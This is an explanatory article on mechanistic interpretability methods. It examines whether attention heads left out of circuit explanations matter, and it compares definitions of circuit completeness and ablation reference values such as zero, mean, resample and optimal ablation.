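# Testing whether the unexplained attention heads of a transformer matter for in-context learning

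## Attention heads, circuits and the heads an explanation leaves out

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its weights and internal activity. Much of their work concerns attention heads, the units that move information from one token position to another. A language model can have a thousand heads or more, and an explanation of how the model does some task usually gives a role to a few dozen at most.

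### What an attention head does

Most later work on heads relies on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At every token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. A standard layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, a final matrix converts this sum into logits. GPT-2 small, which interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

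Within a head, the question of where to get information is separate from the question of what to do with it. Queries and keys settle where. The head multiplies the residual stream at each position by one matrix to get a query vector and by another to get a key vector. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and softmax turns the results into attention weights:

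Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, Q and K are the two matrices, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Values and the output projection settle what the head writes. A third matrix, V, extracts a value vector from each position, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, O, maps the average back into the residual stream:

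outputᵢ = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V xⱼ

Researchers refer to the "QK" and "OV" sides of a head. A head's attention weights from position i sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

Because heads only add to the residual stream, an experimenter can delete one head's term from the sum without affecting the other heads in its layer. But later layers take the altered sum as input, so their outputs may also change, which causes much of the difficulty in testing whether a head matters.

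### Two measures under one name

In-context learning means doing a task that the prompt specifies, with no change to the model's weights. The idea drew wide attention when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then added one example without its answer and scored what the model wrote next. The share of correct answers is the few-shot accuracy.

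The other measure doesn't involve a particular task. A model's loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token before seeing it, so lower is better. Loss falls as the context gets longer, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that for a model of fixed size it falls roughly as a power law in the token's position. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reduced this curve to one number, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices did not change their conclusions. The 500th token is near the end of a 512-token context, and by the 50th a reader can already tell the language and the type of document.

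With that definition, a model that uses its context better gets a more negative score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reverse the sign so that higher is better and rename the quantity "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion with few-shot accuracy.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 language models, the heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy were generally not the ones that mattered most for token-loss difference. Both measures seem to capture how much a model gets out of its prompt, and Olsson and colleagues assumed they were correlated on average. But a long text also gets easier to predict because names and phrases recur in it, and predicting these doesn't require inferring a rule from examples. A claim that a head matters for in-context learning therefore needs to specify the measure.

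### The induction circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. This circuit needs only two heads to continue patterns that have already occurred in the text.

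*What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses the sequence "a b c a b" as its illustration. The right continuation is "c", because "c" followed "b" the first time.

First, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one just before it, regardless of which token is there, and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The stream at "c" then contains both the current token, "c", and the previous token, "b".

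The induction head is in a later layer. At the final "b", its query encodes the current token, "b". Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head added, so the key at "c" encodes "b". This key matches the query, so the head attends to "c". (Neither "b" matches, because each follows an "a", so its key encodes "a".) The OV side then copies the token at the attended position, which raises the logit of "c".

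Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, meaning that the output of one head feeds into the keys of another. It explains why they found induction heads only in models with at least two layers, and why the circuit works for any tokens, including random ones that never occur together in real text.

To identify induction heads, researchers run the model on a random sequence followed by a repeat of it, and measure each head's average attention from a token in the repeat to the token that came after its first occurrence. *What Survives the Reset* counts a head as an induction head if this score exceeds 0.3, and as a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding position exceeds 0.5. Olsson and colleagues also require that an induction head raise the logit of the token it attends to. Any such cutoff is a choice, and changing it reclassifies some heads.

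Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, as measured by loss, in models of every size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but correlational for large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise states that the two heads are sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model but that the mechanism in larger models is more complex.

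### Ablation and activation patching

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the head's output affects the answer.

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input and measuring how the model's performance changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the common replacements: zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on some other input. In one test in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing four heads in a model's first layer cut accuracy on a probe task from 0.843 to 0.151, while zeroing four other heads in the same layer left it nearly unchanged at 0.847.

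Activation patching means copying a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving a component's output on "The Louvre is in", inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checking how far the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the component deals with the landmark, and the test doesn't detect components that deal with, say, English grammar.

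### The heads left over

Wang and colleagues used interventions of this kind to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and each class has a stated function. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the other 118 have no role in the explanation.

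Leftovers of this sort go back to the beginning of the field. In the two-layer model where they found the induction circuit, Elhage and colleagues judged that most heads took no substantial part in composition, and they described those heads as roughly a collection of simple rules linking one earlier token and the current token to a likely next one. (A software bug put an error in the diagram they used here, and they later published a corrected version.)

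Some unexplained heads may be idle. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its attention often goes to the first token, whose value vector tends to be close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads do this when the current token had not occurred before. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found that across 14 language models they could zero more than 12% of heads, on average, while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output was a better guide to whether it was idle than its attention to the first token, which missed heads that spread their attention over several tokens with negligible values. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in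 three models, the heads that attended most to the first token had minimal effect on MMLU when removed individually.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the 12% afresh for every input, though, so it is not a fixed set of useless heads. They also cite earlier work on Llama 2 in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A head that has little effect on one task can matter on another. Heads that each have a negligible effect may also have a larger effect together. In one screen in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), removing any one of 636 of the 640 heads changed the result by at most 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm). But if removing each of a hundred heads worsened the result by 0.01 nats, removing them all would worsen it by 1 nat if their effects added up.

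Other heads may be redundant. Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover heads", which do not normally copy the answer to the output but start doing so when an experimenter ablates the heads that usually do. Ablating a backup head in an otherwise intact model therefore reveals little about what that head can do.

A head may also work against the correct answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports a similar effect in layers 28 to 35, where the unnamed heads work against the correct answer on average. Removing all of them raised the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its competitors, by 0.17 nats for one kind of label and 0.09 for another.

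Finally, the explanation may have missed heads that matter. In the same model, removing the unnamed heads of layers 20 to 27 at first reduced the margin by up to 0.67 nats. A further screen then found more heads that mattered, including two of a type already in the explanation. With these added to the named set, removing the rest reduced the margin by at most 0.10 nats. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies a related gap in the induction account. It describes heads that have a large effect on few-shot prompts but show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

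When a model keeps some of an ability after heads are ablated, it is often hard to tell whether the remaining heads were contributing all along or stepped in as backups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better several models predicted a block of random tokens the second time it appeared, then ablated the five clearest induction heads in each model. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement. Other heads must have produced the rest, but these percentages alone don't show whether they were already doing so before the ablation.

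The distinction determines how much of the model the explanation covers. If the 118 leftover heads in GPT-2 small were all idle on sentences about Mary and John, the 26-head circuit would fully explain the role of attention. (The MLPs would remain unexplained, since Wang and colleagues did not study them.) If many of the 118 were backups, the circuit could describe the intact model accurately and still give wrong predictions about what happens when someone edits or damages it. If some opposed the answer, the circuit without them could outperform the model it is meant to explain, and its good score could hide the absence of helpful heads. If the leftover heads contributed a large share of the model's performance, the explanation would describe only one contributor among several.

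Researchers do not always test whether the heads they leave unexplained matter. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) found circular patterns in the outputs of some heads of a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They wrote that they had "reasons to believe that the non-circle heads are not essential" and left a careful check to future work.

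## Stating the claim and sorting the heads

Calling the non-circle heads "not essential" could mean that the model does just as well without them, that they can't do anything useful by themselves, or that a model that never had them would have learned the task anyway. A head can fit one of these descriptions but not another, so anyone testing the claim must first state which one they mean.

### Five claims in one sentence

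Let H be the set of all heads in a model, E the explained heads and U the unexplained ones, so that every head belongs to either E or U. Let f(S) be the model's performance on the task when the heads in S work normally and the experimenter ablates all the others, putting a reference value in place of each output. Then f(H) is the performance of the intact model. With no heads working, nothing moves between token positions, so f(∅) should be close to chance on any task that depends on the prompt. A backslash means "without". "The unexplained heads are not needed" can then mean:

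- Each can go alone: f(H \ {u}) ≈ f(H) for every head u in U.
- All can go together: f(E) ≈ f(H).
- By themselves they perform at chance: f(U) ≈ f(∅).
- They add nothing after damage: f(H \ K) ≈ f(E \ K) for every set K of explained heads.
- A model trained without them does as well.

No value of f expresses the claim about training, because training without some heads produces new weights, and the remaining heads may learn other functions. The damage claim is the most demanding of the other four. With K = ∅, it means that all the unexplained heads can be removed together, and with K = E, it means that they perform at chance by themselves. But it doesn't guarantee that each of them can be removed alone.

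Three constructed models show how the claims come apart. The numbers are invented, and performance is a margin on which 0 is chance.

| Constructed model | All heads | One unexplained head removed | All unexplained heads removed | Unexplained heads alone | One explained head removed: with / without the unexplained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair (A explained; B, C unexplained) | 10 | 10 or 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 / 0 |
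| Backup (A1, A2 explained; B unexplained) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 / 0 (A2 removed) |
| Helper and opponent (A explained; B, C unexplained) | 10 | 5 or 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the redundant-pair example, head A adds 4 to the margin, and a later layer adds 6 if it receives a signal from head B, head C or both. If an experimenter removes one head at a time, removing B or C won't change the margin, even though together they supply more than half of it.

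Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The same could happen in a network when two components both push a third towards the upper limit of its response. But Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, in which case removing any of them has a measurable effect. Fully redundant pairs may therefore be rare. Partial redundancy seems more likely, where removing either component reduces performance slightly and removing both reduces it by much more than the sum of the separate reductions.

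In the backup model, A1 finds the relevant place in the prompt and A2 copies the answer from it. B does A2's job almost as well, but only when A2 is missing. Removing B alone causes no loss, and B scores 0 by itself because without A1 it has no place to copy from. Only the damage claim fails. Mueller calls this preemption (Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives), and it occurs in language models, as the backup name mover heads of GPT-2 small show. Preemption is easier to look for than overdetermination, since an experimenter can ablate the heads already known to matter and see which others now have an effect. Overdetermination gives no such hint about which combinations to try.

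The helper adds 5 and the opponent subtracts 5, so removing both changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the joint ablation would conclude that both heads are idle. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a Boolean version. Three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit combines them by XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it working. A search that stops when no single component can be removed may therefore stop too early.

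The effects of ablating heads in real models don't simply add up either. Olsson and colleagues described in-context learning as "a complicated function of which heads are ablated", and they found that ablating most heads other than the induction heads appeared to increase it. They attributed this to tokens that are predictable both from ordinary statistics and from the earlier text. When ablation damages ordinary prediction, the earlier text makes a larger difference to predicting these tokens, so their score, a difference between two losses, goes up. Some heads may therefore look like opponents only because of how f measures performance.

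### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their indirect-object circuit that cover some of these claims. They define F(C) for a circuit C as the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one when everything outside C is set to its mean output. M is the full model.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, which is the claim that all the unexplained heads can be ablated together with little effect on performance. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, keeping 87% of the performance. The correspondence with f isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues count a head separately at each token position. Their circuit contains only 1.1% of the head-position pairs, and the ablation also removes the circuit's heads at positions where they have no role in the explanation.

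Completeness, the damage claim, requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit. Nobody can check every subset, since the circuit's 26 heads alone have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one node at a time by a greedy search to maximize the discrepancy. The random subsets and the classes gave small discrepancies. With the greedy search, they found a subset with a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score, so the circuit fails the criterion as stated.

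They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would have been judged the better explanation on faithfulness alone. But tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete.

Minimality asks whether every part of the circuit earns its place. For each node v in C there should be some set K of other nodes in C for which

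|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The set K is there because a redundant node shows its value only once its duplicates are gone. Every node in the circuit passed with a change of at least 1% of the full model's score, which is a low bar. Minimality says nothing directly about unexplained heads, but it closes a loophole. A researcher could make the claims about U easier to satisfy by moving more heads into E, and if E contained every head they would all be true for lack of anything to remove.

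Later work also uses "completeness" in a second sense. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows several earlier papers in calling a circuit complete if removing it from the model makes performance collapse. Here, that means the unexplained heads perform at chance by themselves. This definition takes one ablation to check, while the original takes millions, but it is weaker. The constructed backup model satisfies it and fails the original. A1 alone would also count as complete, because nothing works without it, even though A1 cannot do the task by itself.

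Chen and colleagues also explain why redundant heads tend to end up on the unexplained side. They describe components as connected by AND gates (all inputs are necessary), OR gates (any one is enough) and ADDER gates (contributions sum). The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. A method that prunes a model down to the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard the other OR inputs, and we should expect to find them in U.

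*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of removing the circuit into a statistical test. If the circuit alone performs the task, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be independent of the full model's score on that prompt. Two circuits that programmers had built into a transformer by hand passed, as did the induction circuit of a small trained transformer. The indirect-object circuit failed, and so did a circuit for completing year ranges in GPT-2 small and one for Python docstrings in a small model. A failure means that the remaining network still carries some information about the task, but not necessarily enough to perform it. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test misses a real dependence, so passing it doesn't prove that the scores are independent.

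All these comparisons need a tolerance, because no two values of f will be exactly equal. The researcher has to decide whether 87% counts as "the same performance", and the decision means more if they make it before seeing the result.

### How researchers sort heads

Any of these tests needs a list of explained heads, and researchers have drawn up such lists in at least four ways.

Researchers usually find induction heads by sorting heads by attention pattern. This method starts from a mechanism that predicts where a head should attend. It requires no ablation, but it finds only the patterns that someone thought to look for.

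Another method is to collect a head's output vectors over many inputs and compute their principal components, which are the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the outputs along the first few components may reveal a shape, such as the circles in the model of He, Doshi and colleagues. But a head whose plot is a shapeless cloud could still carry a useful signal, because later layers may use a direction in which its output varies only slightly.

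The criterion is often a numerical score with a cut-off. Yin and Steinhardt followed earlier work in taking the top 2% of heads on each of their scores, or about one head of 48 in their smallest model and 24 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. In most of their models, the function vector heads, whose average output can make a model do a task, ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A 2% cut-off therefore leaves most of them out of the induction set, while a 10% cut-off would include many of them. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) instead takes the top 2% within each layer. This selects heads evenly across layers, but it can label heads as induction heads in a layer where none of them does much induction.

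Finally, researchers sort heads by causal effect. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find heads that changed the logit difference when replaced, then used those heads' attention patterns to divide them into classes.

Lists obtained from causal effects can change from one run to the next. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, varying how common the tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared across most token-frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The paper compared connections between components, and a head that loses one connection may keep others, so lists of heads probably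 vary less. Still, an extraction may leave out a part only because an equivalent part scored slightly higher.

### Why the partition has to come first

Sorting heads by causal effect makes one of the claims circular. If a researcher calls a head explained because removing it hurt performance, then U contains only heads whose removal did not hurt performance, so the claim that each can be removed alone is true by construction. The other claims remain open, because if two heads are redundant, removing either one alone does not hurt performance, and both end up in U.

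A milder form of the problem arises when researchers look for structure mainly in heads they already know to matter, as Wang and colleagues did. Heads with small effects then get little or no examination, so researchers may report no structure in them partly because nobody looked for it.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose that 100 heads have no effect, and that the measurement error for each has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The largest of the 100 measured effects will typically be about 0.05 nats. If the researcher selects that head and reports its effect on the same prompts, the head will seem to matter, but the effect should disappear on new prompts.

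The remedy is to fix the partition, including any cut-off, before measuring the effects to be reported, and to measure them on data not used in the sorting. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that copy repeated names, uses one set of prompts to select the heads and freeze the list, another to compute the replacement values, and a third to measure the effect. Yin and Steinhardt split whole tasks in the same way, computing function vector scores on 26 tasks and testing ablations on 19 others, eight of them new, so a head could not do well merely because it suited the tasks used to select it.

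A researcher who finds that an unexplained head matters can reasonably improve the explanation by adding that head to the explained set, as happened in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. But the original claim has then failed, and the revised claim needs to be tested on new prompts.

Sorting heads by attention pattern or principal components avoids the circularity because neither criterion uses the effect of removing a head. A test on heads sorted this way can therefore fail. Whether we should expect it to succeed depends on how much we can infer about what a head does from its lack of a recognizable pattern.

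### Why a missing pattern is weak evidence

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this question on Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of balanced brackets. With two types of bracket, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. They limited how deeply brackets could be nested. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model has to know the type of the last unmatched open bracket. The textbook method keeps open brackets on a stack and removes each one when its closing bracket arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do something similar by attending to the last unmatched open bracket.

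Wen and colleagues asked which attention patterns are compatible with solving the task. They consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs, at each position, a vector e that depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. In the second layer, let Q and K be the query and key matrices. Their balance condition is

(e_open − e_close)ᵀ Kᵀ Q (e_q − e_q′) = 0

for every matching pair of brackets (open, close) and any two closing brackets q and q′ from which the layer might attend. In words, the gap between the attention scores of an open bracket and its partner is the same whichever closing bracket the model is currently processing.

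The condition follows because a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next. If a pair still left a net contribution in the attention output, inserting that pair into a string repeatedly would make the contributions add up in one direction. Layer normalisation would then rescale the total to a fixed length, shrinking the influence of everything else towards zero, including that of the unmatched bracket that determines the answer. A model that is right on strings of any length therefore needs the two members of each pair to cancel. They cancel if their value vectors point in opposite directions and the ratio of their attention weights compensates for any difference in the vectors' lengths.

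This fixes a ratio within each pair and leaves the rest of the attention pattern free, so the last unmatched bracket need not stand out. If Q and K are both zero, every position gets equal attention and the condition holds trivially. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers, and no position information beyond the order of processing and a start token, can generate these strings at any length. Models they trained with attention fixed in this way exceeded 99% accuracy. Sorting the heads of such a model by attention pattern would reveal no distinctive pattern in any of them.

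Wen and colleagues prove that the balance condition is necessary for a model that minimises squared error at every string length, has no lower limit on the size of the vectors it rescales, and gives every bracket type a nonzero value vector after centring. Their proof that the condition is also sufficient assumes linearly independent first-layer vectors and a six-layer MLP after the attention step, whereas a standard transformer layer has a two-layer MLP. Much of the computation that finds the right bracket therefore happens in the MLP rather than in the attention pattern. They also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly optimal on strings of a limited length.

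Such a theorem shows only which solutions exist, but in their experiments training generally did not favour the tidy ones. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most attention patterns did not look like a stack, and they differed widely between random initialisations. The average squared distance between the patterns of two standard models on one test string was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received position information, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. With one particular fixed first layer, the distance dropped to 0.24, so the variety depends on the architecture. The models also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, which suggests that they had not learned the exact algorithm.

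The result shows that a head's lack of a visible pattern isn't enough to conclude that it has no function, but it doesn't justify concluding that a given patternless head has one. With one head per layer, there is little question of which heads to leave out, whereas a large language model could have heads that are both patternless and unused. "Unstructured" here also means only "unlike a stack". A uniform head can be explained, since averaging over all earlier brackets is a way of counting them, but a researcher has to look at the value vectors and the MLP to find that explanation.

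Visible patterns can mislead as well. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, and some of its heads attended neatly to one kind of bracket, a pattern unrelated to copying. For language, they cite a 2019 study in which Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads while leaving the others unchanged. On most of the tasks tested, the most important head in each layer tended not to be interpretable. In the same year, Voita and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt during pruning and found that most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions.

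## Choosing how to remove a head

The definition of f(S) did not specify what replaces an ablated head's output, and this choice can decide the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues added a set of connections to a partial copying circuit in the language model Pythia-410m. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points when they replaced the ablated connections with activations from another prompt, by 36 points when they used mean activations, and by 0.1 points when they used zeros. With zeros, the circuit performed near chance with or without the added connections.

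### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways in which replacing a head's output can hurt a model. The first is deletion, in which later layers lose the information about the prompt that the original output carried. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the new value carries false information. Later layers may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or they may receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the head contributes.

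Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and a single component that tells them apart. Without any information from that component, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 nats. Inserting the component's output for the other input removes the same information, but the model then puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

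### Four reference values

Let a(x) be a head's output on prompt x, and let D be the distribution of prompts in the test. The usual choices for the reference value r are:

- Zero ablation: r = 0.
- Mean ablation: r = the average of a(x′) over prompts x′ from D.
- Resample ablation: r = a(x′), where x′ is one prompt drawn from D independently of x.
- Optimal ablation: r = the constant c that minimises the average of KL(M(x) ‖ M_c(x)) over prompts x from D.

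In the last line, M(x) is the intact model's output distribution and M_c(x) is its output when c replaces a(x). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. None of the four values depends on x, so each removes everything the head could pass on about that prompt. They differ in what else they remove and in how much they distort the computation in later layers.

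**Zero.** It helps to split the head's output into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x). The constant part μ can't distinguish one prompt from another, but later layers were trained with it present and may depend on it. Zeroing therefore tends to overstate the importance of a head whose output is mostly constant. It can also understate a head's importance if μ pushes the model away from the right answer, because removing μ then makes up for the loss of δ(x). Li and Janson mention that zero is a fair reference for a model trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". But dropout also encourages the model to spread each computation over redundant components, which makes the model harder to explain.

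**Mean ablation** keeps the head's mean output μ and removes the input-dependent part δ(x). The mean would be the best constant replacement if everything after the head were linear and the loss were squared error, but real models are not linear. For example, if a head's outputs lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which the head never produces, and a later MLP may give unpredictable outputs for it. If so, mean ablation overstates the head's importance.

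The opposite error occurs when the prompts in D are too similar, because the mean preserves whatever they share. If every prompt contains examples of the same task, a function vector head's average output conveys that task, so mean ablation would leave most of the head's contribution in place. Averaging over many tasks avoids this. Experimenters usually compute a separate mean for each token position, but at the last position of the longest prompt, the "mean" may be the head's output on that prompt alone. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

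**Resampling** replaces a head's output with one the head really produces on another prompt. If the head carries the answer and the two prompts have different answers, later layers receive a strong signal for the wrong answer instead of no signal, as in the two-input classifier, and the measured effect is too large. The measured effect can be too small when the prompts have the same answer, which happens half the time with two equally common labels.

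In a common variant, the other prompt matches x in everything except what the task depends on. For the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with random ones. This counterfactual ablation causes fewer conflicts with the rest of the model. However, the reference value depends on x, so it may still carry useful information about the prompt. Someone must also design suitable pairs for each task.

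Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with a fitted constant, so that the component's importance is measured by the best performance the model could have had without it. They fit the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. By construction, it changes the model's output no more than any other reference value that is independent of the prompt. This includes resampled values, because a resampled value is a random choice among constants, so its expected loss is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the minimum.

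Li and Janson compared the methods on every head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the larger effects of the other three to spoofing. On that reading, about nine-tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component came from inserting a zero rather than from losing information.

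The ablation method also changed which components looked important. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. These figures suggest that zero ablation distorts the ranking of components as well as the size of their effects, though counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth.

A fitted constant can understate a head's importance too. In GPT-2 small, a head outputs 64 numbers before projection into the residual stream, so replacing the 118 heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit would mean fitting 7,552 numbers at each position. These numbers would be the same for every prompt, but they could push the model towards the task, much as a function vector does. Li and Janson acknowledge that fitted constants may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use, though they think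 this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms waste capacity. But the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that some spare mechanisms exist. A fitted constant can still overstate importance as well. If a head always conveys precise information, it may have no neutral value, and even the best constant will give later layers wrong information.

Because the fitted constant gives the smallest effect, a test with zeros and a test with fitted constants support different conclusions. If an experimenter zeroes all the unexplained heads and the output barely changes, the best constants would change it no more, and there is little reason to worry about the reference value. If zeroing them does a lot of damage, the cause could be either deletion or spoofing. Damage that persists with well-fitted constants is much better evidence that the model needed something those heads took from the prompt.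 And if constants work where zeros fail, the model needs a fixed vector in that place but not the heads' processing of the prompt. (The guarantee applies to the loss used for fitting. Accuracy can behave differently.)

### A contrast that disappeared under a mean reference

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared two kinds of attention heads in a small language model trained on step-by-step solutions from a larger one. "Reasoning heads" appeared in the model's circuits only after this training, and "base heads" appeared only before it. Zero-ablating the reasoning heads lowered the model's score on American Mathematics Competitions problems from 66.2 to 59.0, and zero-ablating the base heads lowered it to 53.0. In a pilot with mean ablation, removing five heads of either kind lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

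Park and colleagues concluded that the mean reference separated the two sets poorly, and they used zeros for their main results. They point out that maths prompts vary widely in length, content and stage of reasoning, which makes it hard to build a suitable distribution to average over. A badly matched mean could well do enough damage to hide a real difference between the sets. Alternatively, the two sets may matter about equally for what they compute from each prompt, and the difference under zero ablation may come from the constant parts of their outputs. The pilot can't distinguish these explanations, and a reference value isn't more accurate just because it produces a larger contrast between the sets.

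When Park and colleagues zeroed a set of heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the same model scored 0 on all four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. In a larger model of the same family, zeroing the trivia heads lowered the AMC score only from 81.9 to 79.5. A score of 0 on every benchmark looks more like a broken model than the loss of a particular skill. Park and colleagues treat a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, not as an accurate estimate of what the heads do.

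### Where in the layer to intervene

An experimenter also has to make sure that the intervention removes the intended head. In GPT-2 small, the usual implementation joins the 64 numbers from each of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Writing z₁ to z₁₂ for the heads' results and O₁ to O₁₂ for the corresponding blocks of the matrix, the layer adds this to the residual stream (apart from a constant bias):

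O₁z₁ + O₂z₂ + … + O₁₂z₁₂

To remove head h, the experimenter replaces z_h before multiplying by the output matrix. That matrix mixes the heads, so each head generally contributes to all 768 channels of the layer's output. Zeroing the h-th slice of 64 channels in that output is a mistake, because it removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves head h's contribution to the other 704 channels untouched.

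In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this error in existing code and measured its consequences. The task was to predict the last word of a four-word sequence after seeing the whole sequence once and then its first three words again. Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both ways and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The effects of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

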